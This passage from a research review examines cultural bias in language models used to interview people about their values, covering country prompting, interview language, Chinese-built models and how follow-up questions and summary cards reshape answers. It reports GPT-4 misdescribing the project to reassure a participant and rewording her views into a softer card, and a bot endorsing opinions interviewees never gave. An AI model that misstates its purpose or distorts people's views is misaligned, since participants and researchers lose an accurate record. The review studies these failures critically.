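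The audit also has only one author, ten dilemmas, one survey item for each, and machine translations that no native speaker checked. Most of the imaginary users say what they want. The wife, for example, writes that she does not want to give up her career, so advice that supports her counts as individualist, though an aunt in Lagos might give the same advice. Without human advisers for comparison, the audit cannot show how much of the score comes from the model's own leaning.

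The audit therefore supports the conclusion that all three models tended to centre their advice on personal choice, and that naming a country moved them somewhat away from individualism. DeepSeek-V3 rated the advice at about 4.6 out of 5 for autonomy. The audit's headline claim, that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values, needs better anchors.

### Asking a model to answer as someone from a country

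Most research on correcting the lean uses country prompting, instructing the model to answer as a person from a given country. The usual starting point is a study by Tao and colleagues (2024), which *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) summarises. They gave five GPT models ten WVS questions in English, first asking for the answers of an average human being and then for those of an average person born and living in a named country. When the prompt named no country, the answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the answers of models newer than GPT-3.5 closer to those of its population, but for some countries it didn't help or made the match worse.

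*LLMs and Cultural Values* extends this to ten models, 63 survey items and 11 languages. Each prompt had four versions. Three were in the local language and specified either no perspective, that of "a human" or a national one, such as that of "an Egyptian person". The fourth was in English and specified the national perspective. Running every combination 12 times produced 332,640 responses. Naming the nationality improved the match with survey data more than using the local language did, and doing both was no better than naming the nationality in English. Jeripity Venkata's audit found the same pattern in a different task, which makes the pattern more credible.

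Neither method removed the default, and under every prompt the models' answers stayed closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The answers were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on social tolerance. A model that mostly chooses neutral answers will look close to any country whose averages lie near the middle of the scales, so Japan's place on this list does not necessarily mean the models have absorbed Japanese values.

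The models in that test date from 2024 or earlier. Daryani and colleagues' results, described above, suggest that newer models adapt better to a named country. But all of these tests measure how well a model imitates a population, not how well it understands a particular person from that population.

Other descriptions in the instructions can also affect the values a model expresses. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open models answered the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map when told to respond as people in 234 occupations, with no country mentioned. The answers mostly stayed in a broadly Western region of the map but shifted within it. Answers given as accountants and cybersecurity staff were more secular, and those given as people working in religion were more traditional. Counselling and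 therapy were among the fields furthest towards self-expression. Elicitation prompts often give the model a role too, and casting it as a warm, counsellor-like interviewer might strengthen a lean towards self-expression. This is a guess, because the study had models answer as counsellors, not interview as them, but a team can easily try a plainer role.

### Speaking the participant's language

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that is good at a language also understands what its speakers value, using nine models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The researchers asked each model, in the language being tested and without naming a country, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their answers. Another model marked each answer as for, against or neither. The score for a topic was the share of answers in favor,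 leaving out those marked neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8, or 0.875. The researchers then checked whether topics that were popular in the imagined surveys were also popular among real people in the WVS and its European counterpart.

Models with better language ability did not reliably match the local population more closely. They did among Google's Gemma models, in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, ability was unrelated to the match in Danish and Dutch, and better ability went with a worse match in English and Portuguese. Among the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, the match improved with ability only in Danish and Dutch. All nine models were closer to Americans than to the local population when prompted in Portuguese, compared with one in Danish and none in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a language spoken mainly in one country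 gives the model more uniform text to learn from.

That explanation rests on shaky data. In an earlier preprint of the same study, Rystrøm and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with five of six models leaning towards American values in Dutch and none in Portuguese. Between the versions they added the OLMo models and changed the model that marks the answers, among other things. If a revised method can reverse the result for a language, a team should not rely on one such test to decide that its model is safe to use in Dutch. In both versions, however, language ability and cultural match don't rise together across all model families.

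Evidence from Danish and Dutch also reveals little about the populations that models represent worst, since Denmark and the Netherlands are WEIRD societies. *One Model, Many Morals* covers a wider range of languages. It compares the moral judgements of 13 open models with judgements that people made in their own languages, so translation cannot explain the differences. The models' F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Larger commercial models may do better, but the lower scores in Arabic and Hindi are a reason for caution about interviewing in those languages.

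Hindi also shows why a shift in the expected direction isn't enough. In *One Model, Many Morals*, the model whose reasoning the researchers examined most closely argued mainly from duty in Hindi and mainly from consequences in the other five languages. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, Hindi also produced by far the most family-minded advice. Yet the models' judgements matched people's own least well in Hindi, even though someone who expects Indians to be dutiful might take both results as signs of cultural sensitivity. The two studies used different models, and the Hindi speakers were judging different dilemmas, but more duty in the output does not guarantee a better match.

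There are still good reasons to interview people in their own language. Some participants can't take part otherwise, and many will describe a meaningful experience more precisely in the language in which they lived it. But translation can change a question's meaning. The first-language speakers who helped with *LLMs and Cultural Values* worked partly from the official WVS translations, and even those differ. Where the English item says "having casual sex", the German version refers to intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. If a team translated an abortion scenario as loosely, the wording alone could produce different answers in two countries.

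### Models made in China

Another option is to choose a model from a developer outside the West. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* tests ten Chinese and ten American models on 19 WVS items about what is justifiable and on a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire, with 20 runs in each condition. It compares the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents. All 20 models' answers were closer to those of the Americans.

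On the WVS items, the models resembled American participants more than Chinese participants, by about 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Prompting in the participants' language and telling the model that it had their nationality each raised the resemblance by about 0.04. On the moral foundations questionnaire, both effects were below 0.02.

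A few topics produced most of the gap. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment less justifiable, than the Chinese participants did. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. The causes are uncertain because developers keep their training data secret. The study offers three possible explanations. Chinese developers may train partly on the output of American models, about half of the web is in English, and training every model to be "harmless" may favour the moral concern with care that Americans rate highly.

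Some research suggests that the developer's country makes more difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found Chinese models collectivist and American models individualist, though their human comparison group was 30 Chinese students. Zhou and colleagues, as described above, found the Chinese model Qwen less WEIRD than GPT-3.5. But Chinese and American models can differ from each other and still both be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. When collecting people's values, how closely a model matches those people matters more than how it differs from other models, and on the evidence in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a Chinese model is a poor remedy for Western skew. That evidence can't be extended to models from elsewhere, such as India or the Gulf states, or to models that a local team has trained further on its own data.

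### Why a country label can bring in a stereotype

Naming a country in the prompt can lead the model to rely on its own picture of the population, which may be wrong. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites Kharchenko and colleagues (2024), who suggest that models may hold their knowledge of other cultures largely in English, and so from an outsider's point of view. It also cites an Anthropic study, which found that asking a model to take a national perspective could bring its answers closer to that country's but could also lead to stereotyping.

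Jeripity Venkata presents Japan as a case of this, but the evidence is thin because the reversal depends on Japan's very high anchors. When users named their country, the score for advice to Japanese users writing in Japanese fell from 3.90 to 3.63, but the score for Mexicans writing in Spanish fell further, from 4.05 to 3.52. Either drop could reflect sensitivity or stereotyping, and only valid local data could show which.

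A model with accurate information about a country can still misrepresent the people in it. In the earlier example of parents on a scale from discipline to curiosity, the model's default *d* was 7 and its weight *w* in the record was 0.25, so a parent at her country's average of 3 was recorded at 4. If the model uses the correct average for her country, *d* becomes 3 and her record is correct.

A parent in the same country who cares a great deal about curiosity might stand at 8. Her record is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 = 7.75 without the label and 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.75 with it, so the label moves her a full point towards what her compatriots think. The label corrects the country's average, but with or without it, the recorded differences between people are a quarter smaller than the real ones. The label most distorts the records of people who disagree with the majority around them, yet a report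 that compares only national averages would show an improvement.

A label only changes what the model fills in. Letting participants say and correct more would help both parents, because the model would have less to fill in.

### Settings the evidence favours

No choice of model removes the cultural skew, so a team should compare two or three models, whatever their country of origin, on its own scenarios and participants. It should then use the same version in every country, because otherwise a difference between the results from Kenya and Germany might come from a software update. Jeripity Venkata fixed the exact versions for this reason, although a hosted model's replies can still vary slightly from run to run.

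The participant's own language is the better default for the conversation because it helps the participant, but using it shouldn't count as a correction for skew. Native speakers should check the translated scenarios and read some of the interviews, especially in languages such as Hindi and Arabic. Where the model handles the language badly, human interviewers may be safer.

There is less reason to name the participant's country in an interview than in a survey simulation. Naming the country is the most effective prompt for making a model resemble a population, but an interviewer can ask the participant about her circumstances. If she says that her parents live with her and expect her to decide with them, the model doesn't have to infer this from "I am from India". So the evidence favours leaving nationality out of the interviewer's instructions and giving the model a plain role with no profession.

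Even without a country label, the model can infer a person's country from the language, a name or the mention of a festival. In the audit, using Hindi changed the advice more than also naming India did. A team that has reasons to include the label can put it in English instructions, since adding the local language brought no further gain. It should also run some of the interviews without the label and compare the records, particularly those of people whose views are unusual for their country.

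## How the model's questions can shape an answer

Even a model with well-chosen settings has to decide what to ask next, and that decision affects which of a participant's concerns are recorded. Someone who opposes abortion may believe that God forbids it, regret a choice of her own and find comfort in prayer. If the interviewer asks only about comfort, the record will leave out her belief and her regret. In the formula given earlier, the weight *w* of the model's default can therefore be above zero even when every recorded word is the participant's own.

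### Four ways of asking about a value

Klingefjord and colleagues found that asking people directly about their values was not enough, because most people reply with goals, norms, rules or slogans. They gave GPT-4 four questioning strategies. It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when she makes similar choices guided by the same value. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the slogan or rule is there to make possible. If she cannot answer, it can ask for a story from her own life. If she has no story, it can ask about someone she admires for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

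The strategies are supposed to make the results harder to manipulate. A person can repeat a slogan from a speech, but she knows what acting on a value involves only if she does it regularly. The strategies work best for people who can describe their lives as a series of personal choices. Klingefjord and colleagues define a meaningful choice as one that bears on a person's character or identity. A woman whose parents chose her husband and her occupation may have strong values but few such choices to describe. The question about role models might suit her better, but GPT-4 asks it only after the request for a personal story has failed. The trial could not show whether this matters, because all its participants were American.

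GPT-4 collects some attentional policies, then checks that they are not merely instrumental. A policy passes if the person sees attending to it as part of living well, so consulting the Bible because it settles arguments quickly would fail. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the distinction is "a bit vague", and it is hard to apply to obedience. A believer may keep a commandment because God gave it, without thinking about whether keeping it makes her own life better.

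In the one interview published in full, GPT-4 also does something that is not among the four strategies. It restates the participant's last answer in its own words before each new question. This lets her catch a misunderstanding, but the next question builds on the restatement, so a small change in one restatement can carry over into the rest of the conversation.

### From a command to a card

The published interview is an extreme case. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to rate how ideological the participants' first replies were, then picked the highest-rated reply to the abortion scenario, in which a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT what to do.

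The participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion, because life is sacred to God, the baby feels pain and has a soul, and she would be committing murder. GPT-4 restated this as valuing life as sacred and "aligning actions according to religious teachings", which left out the instruction to the girl and the claim of murder. It then asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values.

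She didn't tell one. She replied that she was a Christian too, cited the commandment against killing, and argued that people in ancient times could abort babies, yet God never exempted babies from the commandment. GPT-4 responded that her faith strongly influenced her decisions. It again asked her to describe a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her, and to say what she had paid attention to.

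This time she told a story, though not about being guided by faith. She had once thought she was pregnant, and although she was already a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was in college and more concerned about herself. GPT-4 said that she seemed to have been torn between her situation and her faith, although she had not mentioned being torn.

GPT-4 then asked what stood out when she looked back. She said that she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. GPT-4 inferred that she valued "the process of maturation and reflection" and the changes in perspective it can bring. She had said which side of a question she ended up on, but GPT-4 described her as valuing reconsideration. It then asked what she attended to in such moments, and offered feelings, thoughts and meaningful moments as examples.

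She answered that she thinks of how others would feel and not just of herself. She remembered being scared and worried, and said that she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. GPT-4 next restated her answer as a way of making decisions, in which she attends to her fear and worry, considers other people's feelings and reflects on the full outcomes. This turned her admission that she had not fully considered the outcome into a habit of considering it, a lesson she may well have drawn but had not stated.

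GPT-4 asked whether these elements opened up new possibilities and helped her towards the right path. She replied that they would, *if* she remembered to look to the Bible, which tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance. She had made scripture the condition for everything else, but GPT-4 restated it as one more item on a list, saying that she consulted religious texts in addition to attending to feelings and outcomes. It asked whether this made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both, almost in GPT-4's words.

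GPT-4 then presented a card titled "Religious Adherence", with the summary "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." Its four policies were situations in which the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The card does not mention the sanctity of life, the commandment, the Bible or abortion. It also leaves out the fear, worry and concern for others that GPT-4 had drawn out over several questions. It includes loyalty and blessing, which she had not mentioned.

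She accepted the card on condition that the person was a Christian. She explained that other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate hers. GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to her personal values and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 then asked her to consider only ChatGPT's interactions with her. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, and the card was submitted unchanged.

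GPT-4 misdescribed the project when it reassured the participant. It had opened the interview by asking how ChatGPT should respond to somebody else's question, and Klingefjord and colleagues want the moral graph to guide a model's conversations with anyone whose situation fits a context. "When the user is a Christian" could have been a moral context in MGE, but MGE takes its contexts from the scenario, not from what participants say, so the condition she stated three times could not become a context.

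Although the girl in the scenario is a Christian, the card differs from what the participant wanted. If she believed that her faith permits abortion, the card would have ChatGPT help her act on that belief, but the participant wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have an abortion.

### Whether the model or the method softened the value

One explanation is that GPT-4 softened what she said, although it had strategies that would have kept more of her view. The strategy for rules is to ask what the rule protects, but GPT-4 never asked this about the commandment. Her first sentence named Jesus as a role model, but GPT-4 never asked what he would pay attention to. A card in the prescribed format could have listed commandments that bear on the decision, the life of the unborn child, and what Jesus would want for the girl, since a person can look for all of these when choosing. GPT-4 instead asked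 about her inner life and then wrote a card that would suit a believer of any religion. This fits Kirgis's earlier finding that models judge violations of authority and sanctity more leniently than Americans do.

The other explanation is that the method excludes claims about how other people should live, and that GPT-4 applied the method correctly. The prompt used to rate the opening replies lists "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology. Klingefjord and colleagues count "Abortion is Murder" among the divisive slogans whose underlying values the interview should uncover. They present this conversation as a success and describe the resulting value as "a substantial reduction in ideology". The votes then moved the result further in the same direction. The card ended up in a religious branch of the moral graph, where the winning value, "Faith-anchored personal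 growth", stresses personal conscience and the individual's own relationship with their faith.

A good argument for such an exclusion is that ChatGPT talks with people of every religion and can't satisfy both a Christian who wants Muslims to convert and a Muslim who wants Christians to convert. Participants' answers are more likely to be compatible if they describe what they live by than if they describe what everyone else should do. But the rule that religious conviction should guide only the believer's own choices is itself a view about how people should live together, and many people reject it, including this participant.

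The exclusion also matters for comparing cultures. The moral questions in the WVS, on which countries differ widely, ask about anyone's conduct, not just the respondent's own. A procedure that turns such judgements into personal commitments would, by its design, record smaller differences between countries even with an unbiased interviewer.

Telling the two explanations apart would require interviews by trained people using the same four strategies, and Klingefjord and colleagues ran none. Both explanations could be partly true. The participant was American, so her interview illustrates how questions can change an answer but is not evidence that they change answers more in Lagos than in Ohio.

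### How AI interviewers follow up

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice version of GPT-4o interviewed 15 students at an American university about their use of AI tools. Two researchers sorted all 428 of its turns by type. Only 21 turns, about 5%, asked for an example or more detail about something the student had said. Another 116 just acknowledged the answer.

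The model's instructions were to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with a question contained at least two. Students often answered only the first. GPT-4 also asked more than one question at a time in the abortion interview, where five of its six follow-up turns before the card contained two questions.

The students who praised the bot's listening cited its paraphrases, not its stock acknowledgements, which some found hollow. Paraphrasing therefore helps keep people engaged. It might also make them less likely to dispute a paraphrase that is slightly wrong, though the study did not test this. The participant in the abortion interview challenged the card but never directly challenged a paraphrase.

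Zhang, Kim and colleagues also noticed that the bot often praised or endorsed what it heard. After a student described companies using AI to generate data and train staff, the bot said that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes", an opinion the student had not expressed. In an interview about values, such remarks would signal which answers the interviewer approves of. One of the 15 students said the bot had put its own bias on the conversation.

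The study has no comparison group of human interviewers, and the researchers settled their coding by discussion without measuring how often they had initially agreed. They treat the percentages as describing one model with a simple prompt at one point in time. A newer model with a more careful prompt may do better.

Guven and colleagues compared AI interviewers with human ones. Participants in both groups could skip questions. Five of the 20 people interviewed by the AI skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 people interviewed by a person did. People may find it easier to decline a machine's questions, or the AI may have pressed them too often, since seven of its interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. If people in some countries skip more questions than people in others, the model will have less information about them and will have to fill in more itself.

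*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of earlier research on AI voice interviewers, concludes that they are particularly useful where follow-up questions are not crucial, and on sensitive topics where people might adjust their answers for a human listener. MGE meets only the second condition, because abortion is a sensitive topic but the method depends on follow-up questions to get from people's slogans to their values.

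### Asking as an insider or an outsider

A model may also ask different questions depending on where it thinks the participant comes from. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) tested this by having five models write interview scripts. Each of 4,000 prompts cast the model as a reporter interviewing a local person about culture in one of ten countries. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged whether the reporter's language sounded like that of an outsider to the interviewee's culture.

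On average across the five models, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 11% of the scripts set in the United States, 36% of those set in India, 47% in China, 61% in Zambia and 83% in Papua New Guinea. Words typical of the American scripts included "inclusion" and "individualism". Those typical of the Chinese scripts included "piety" and "lantern", and those typical of the Papua New Guinea scripts included "tribes" and "ceremonial".

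A model that asks people about the values it associates with their culture could exaggerate the differences between cultures. If it asks a dancer in Lusaka about tradition and a dancer in Chicago about self-expression, their answers will make the Zambian seem traditional and the American expressive, even though the two might have given similar answers to the same question.

An outsider's stance can help an interviewer, because an outsider has reason to ask what a practice means when an insider may assume she already knows. Because the model is familiar with American culture, it could accept a phrase such as "my own choice" in an American interview without asking what the person means by it.

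*InsideOut* is indirect evidence, however, because the models wrote both the questions and the answers. The prompts asked for interviews about culture, which invites talk of festivals and customs. The United States is the only Western country in the sample, so the study did not test whether the models also treat Germans or Canadians as insiders. The scripts were also difficult to judge. Two human annotators who labelled 100 of them agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement among the two annotators and o4-mini was 0.53.

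Wan and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. Giving GPT-4o passages about each culture from Wikipedia and Reddit did not help, so a lack of facts was probably not the main problem. Telling the model to ask open, factual questions and avoid assumptions narrowed the gap, as did having it criticise and rewrite its scripts, but largely by making the American scripts sound like an outsider's too. With the most elaborate procedure, the share of GPT-4o's scripts that sounded like an outsider's rose from 0% to 80% for the United States and from about 61% to 93% on average for the other nine countries, in a subset of about 50 scripts each. This may be reasonable for collecting values, since a model that avoids assumptions about every country at least treats participants alike.

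In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 researchers who interview people professionally conducted interviews in which a colleague voiced follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. They learned where the questions came from only afterwards. Some feared that the model would use discriminatory or culturally inappropriate wording, such as a remark about an immigrant's accent, and that they would be unable to smooth it over. Two thought that a model following language guidelines could make fewer mistakes than a person, especially with someone there to step in. The study reports opinions, not observed harms. Most of the participants were early in their careers, and a researcher played the interviewee throughout.

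### Anthropic's interviews in 70 languages

The largest use of an AI interviewer across countries is Anthropic's study of Claude users. After trying the tool on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account in December 2025, so the participants were self-selected.

Claude asked each person a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. It first asked what the person would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then whether AI had taken a step towards that vision, and later how AI might develop in ways that went against that vision or the person's values. Asking everyone the same main questions makes the answers easier to compare. But the opening question is about what AI would do "for you", which may favour personal hopes over hopes for a family or a community. About 9% of the participants named changing society as their main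 hope.

Anthropic acknowledges that asking people about their hopes before their worries may have led them to dwell on the positive and on tensions between the two. It argues that the overlap between a hope and its matching fear varied too much between topics for question order to explain everything. That argument concerns hopes and fears within one person, so it doesn't show whether the questions work equally well in Korean and Spanish.

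Classifiers built on Claude assigned each person one main hope from nine categories, but could place their worries in several. Claude also rated each conversation's sentiment towards AI from 1 to 7. The study's main text includes no check of the classifiers' accuracy by language and leaves further detail on the method to an appendix.

Such a check matters because the study reports regional differences. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents voiced no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic suggests that AI may have entered daily work less in Sub-Saharan Africa and that its users in poorer countries may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. A similar gap could arise if the model asked about worries more persistently in some languages or missed worries that were worded politely. Some regional samples were also very small. The study gives percentages for Central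 Asia, where it had fewer than 500 respondents.

Sorting answers into categories can hide the values behind them. Financial independence was the main hope of 15% of East Asian participants, the highest share of any region. When Anthropic's researchers read the interviews, they found that these people often linked money to family obligations and filial piety, the duty of children to respect and care for their parents. One Korean participant wanted money to look after their parents in retirement. In a table, this person looks the same as an American who wants to stop working. In this case, the follow-up questions had drawn out the difference before the classification lost it, so the researchers could recover it by reading the conversations.

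### Tests outside the West

An AI interviewer also needs testing on people whose background differs from that of its developers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes 15 studies in which five AI interviewers spoke with 450 people on three topics, including Asian American identity and politics. Each interviewer used the same guide and spoke with 30 people per topic. The studies were meant to check simulated interviews against real ones, so they do not compare AI with human interviewers. But a team could use the same design to study values. If several models ask similar people the same questions, differences between the interview records probably come from the interviewer.

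*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites work by Lang and Eskenazi (2025), who used an AI interviewer with college students in Peru, and reports its own trial of a 123-question survey with 104 American adults. Both studies used structured surveys, which give the interviewer little freedom over what to ask. Their success shows that people will talk to an AI interviewer, but offers little guidance on how it handles an unexpected rule or story.

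Some projects keep human interviewers and use AI elsewhere. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) describes one whose proof-of-concept phase used human interviewers for countries including Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Peru and Singapore. Human interviewers cost more and limit the number of interviews, but in a values project they would also provide the human comparison that the MGE trial lacks.

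### Choosing the questions

For cross-national work, the approach used by both Anthropic and Guven and colleagues seems best. People write the main questions, and the model writes only the follow-ups. A completely fixed list would bring back the problem that MGE was designed to solve, since a participant who replies with a rule would never be asked what lies behind it. Complete freedom would let the model ask different questions of each person, and perhaps of each culture. In MGE, a team could fix the order of the four strategies and require the model to ask about the underlying good whenever someone states a rule. The team should also log which strategy the model used at each turn, to check whether Nigerians get more requests for stories about tradition than Americans do.

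The students' interviews showed that instructions alone will not enforce this. Zhang, Kim and colleagues suggest a second step that checks each question before the participant receives it, to confirm that it is a single question and follows from the last answer. The delay is a serious drawback in a spoken interview but a minor one in a text chat. Guven and colleagues also had to discard all four AI interviews from their first day, because the system repeated questions and once produced long unrelated passages. A pilot in every language would catch such failures before they affect one country's data.

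Quoting participants is safer than restating their answers. GPT-4 could have quoted the abortion participant's statement that the Bible "will tell us how" and asked what she does when it applies to a decision. That would still have acknowledged her answer, without adding scripture to a list she had not made. But the model still chooses which passage to quote, and none of these studies tested whether participants find a quotation as attentive as a paraphrase. When the model does restate an answer, it should check the restatement with the participant before building on it. If it offers praise, it should praise the effort of answering rather than the opinion.

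There are still good reasons to interview people in their own language, but the four strategies need to be translated along with the scenarios. "What do you pay attention to when you choose?" is an odd question even in English, and asking what good a divine command serves could sound like a challenge to God in any language. One student in the study by Zhang, Kim and colleagues spoke English as a second language and liked that the bot never seemed confused or impatient, so being interviewed in English may be less of an obstacle for fluent speakers than a team might expect.

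The native speakers who check the translated scenarios should check the main questions too. They need to read complete interviews, because a problem such as the one in the abortion interview appears only in the follow-ups. They should mark each point where a question changed the subject or a restatement added something. For sensitive topics, a local interviewer could approve, hold or skip each question that the model suggests, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend for AI-assisted interviews. This loses much of the saving from automation, so a team may want to do it only for the languages and topics in which the reviewers found the most problems.

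## How the model's wording can change a value

Because MGE does not compare interview transcripts, the model has to condense each conversation into a few short lines. It can change a value in doing so, even when every question was fair.

### From transcript to card

After the interview has produced a set of attentional policies, a second prompt tells GPT-4 to turn them into the card, where every policy starts with a noun in capitals, such as "MOMENTS" or "ROLE MODELS". Klingefjord and colleagues want people to recognise the value as their own, and they want an annotator or another model to be able to judge whether a chatbot's reply follows it. They also like having a model write the cards because they can adjust how specific the wording is, which helps a value carry over to new situations. This adjustment also affects how much local detail stays on the card.

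The format can also change whom the value is about. A participant talks about her own life, but the trial's cards describe what ChatGPT should do for "the user". The policies of "Igniting Curiosity", from the parenting scenario, concern moments when the user's eyes light up and signs of curiosity in the user. The user here is the parent, and the boy appears only in the summary, as one of the "others" whose curiosity the user might spark. A value about what a family or a congregation owes its members would also have to centre on a single user. A team could word the cards differently, and Klingefjord and colleagues' own sample cards on honesty are in the first person.

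### From religious leader to wise mentors

The clearest case is the Meaning Alignment Institute's example, mentioned earlier, in which "Talk to the local religious leader" becomes a wish for wise mentors. Klingefjord and colleagues compare a similar rule, "Follow the word of the religious leader", with two attentional policies that people in the trial did express: finding people in the girl's life "with more wisdom and life experience", and helping her see her life through the eyes of someone older. Klingefjord and colleagues don't claim that the people who expressed these policies began with the rule, so the example illustrates the translation they intend but doesn't document a real case.

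The translation keeps much of the advice. The girl should still not decide alone, and she should talk to someone with more experience of life, not only to a chatbot. But a retired teacher, an aunt who has left the church or a counsellor at a clinic could all be wise mentors, so the translation drops the faith as well as the religious leader's authority over the decision. It also drops the community, because a local leader serves a congregation that will still be around the girl after she has decided, whereas she can pick a mentor from anywhere.

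Klingefjord and colleagues also translate a slogan from the other side of the debate, "Pro-choice", into policies about encouraging the person to make her own choice and finding actions that affirm her autonomy. These policies reflect freedom and agency, the broad values they name behind the slogan. They name authority and tradition as the values behind the religious rule, but the matching policies keep only some of the tradition, in the respect for older people, and none of the authority. Two illustrations can't establish that the method treats the two sides unequally, but a team could make the same comparison for all its cards.

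The institute argues that "wise mentors" is the underlying value because religious rules and slogans often exist to protect such values. Klingefjord and colleagues add that people sometimes adopt a position because of peer pressure or a wish to share a cause with others, in which case recording the slogan reveals little about what they care about. The institute also describes the result as a "more universal value that many would agree with", which suits its aim of one chatbot that people everywhere can consider wise.

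Wide agreement with the wording of a value is not evidence that the value is deep. Many people would agree that a frightened girl needs wise people to talk to, partly because that wording takes no position on who has the right to guide her. A team that treats the more widely shared wording as the truer one will find that cultures agree whatever their members believe. The card format doesn't require translating values into such general terms, since it has room for a policy such as "GUIDANCE from my pastor that bears on this decision".

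The trial did not have people write cards from the same transcripts, so it is unclear how much of such a change comes from GPT-4 and how much from the method. The closest evidence on what a model adds comes from experiments that compare what people write with and without one.

### Writing with a model's help

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While writing, 36 Indians and 29 Americans chosen at random received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused. The rest wrote without suggestions.

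In an average task, the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions and the Americans 19%. The model's words made up 53% of the Indians' finished texts and 42% of the Americans'. Suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure with a maximum of 1. Most of the movement was towards American writing. Suggestions brought the Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to what Americans wrote unaided, and the Americans' texts 0.12 closer to what Indians wrote unaided, both of which are small effects.

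GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants kept their own subjects, but their descriptions changed. One person writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, writing with GPT-4o, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the worship, and ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth". Of the texts about biryani, the one written alone described a regional recipe with nutmeg, while the one written with GPT-4o mentioned "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues chose these pairs as illustrations, and different people wrote the two texts in each pair.

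The last line of the second Diwali text would suit Christmas equally well, though nothing in the text is false and its writer presumably approved of it. This is much the same change as the one from religious leader to wise mentors, but here no one gave instructions to make it. The change also appeared in writing that wasn't about festivals or food. A program that Agarwal and colleagues trained to tell Indian from American leave requests was right 83% of the time when people wrote alone and 60% when they wrote with suggestions.

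A values card might show more distortion or less. Indians who work on an international platform such as Prolific may know American culture better than most Indians do, so others might be further from the model's defaults. But Agarwal and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context, and a model that writes a card has a whole interview for context.

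A card is also more like a finished draft than like autocomplete, since the participant can accept or correct it. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied such drafts with 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails in their native language to an imaginary supervisor about awkward situations, such as refusing a task. They wrote one email alone, and for the other two they could edit an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other. Without a draft, the Japanese participants used more apologies, softened requests and similar expressions per 100 words than the Americans.

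On average, more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, whichever style it was in. The indirect draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90 expressions per 100 words, and the direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70. Drafts in the style of the participants' own culture moved the counts by only 0.53 and 0.23. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because people who keep nine-tenths of a draft end up close to its style, and an unfamiliar style is further from their own. The more important result for values cards is that people corrected very little. Draft text made up 87% of the Japanese participants' emails when the draft was too direct and 90% when its style was familiar. The Americans also made few edits, and about as many to one kind of draft as to the other.

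The experiment probably overstates the risk for cards. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts for their contrast in style and did not base them on anything the participants had said. They also excluded people who had not asked for both drafts, about a third of the Americans and hardly any of the Japanese, so the American sample leaned towards people willing to use AI. Politeness is also not a value in MGE's sense, though deference to a superior comes close. Still, the results suggest that the right to edit a card is a weak safeguard. They also suggest that the distortion need not make records more Western, because a model with Japanese habits could distort an American's record just as readily.

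### Summaries by an early model

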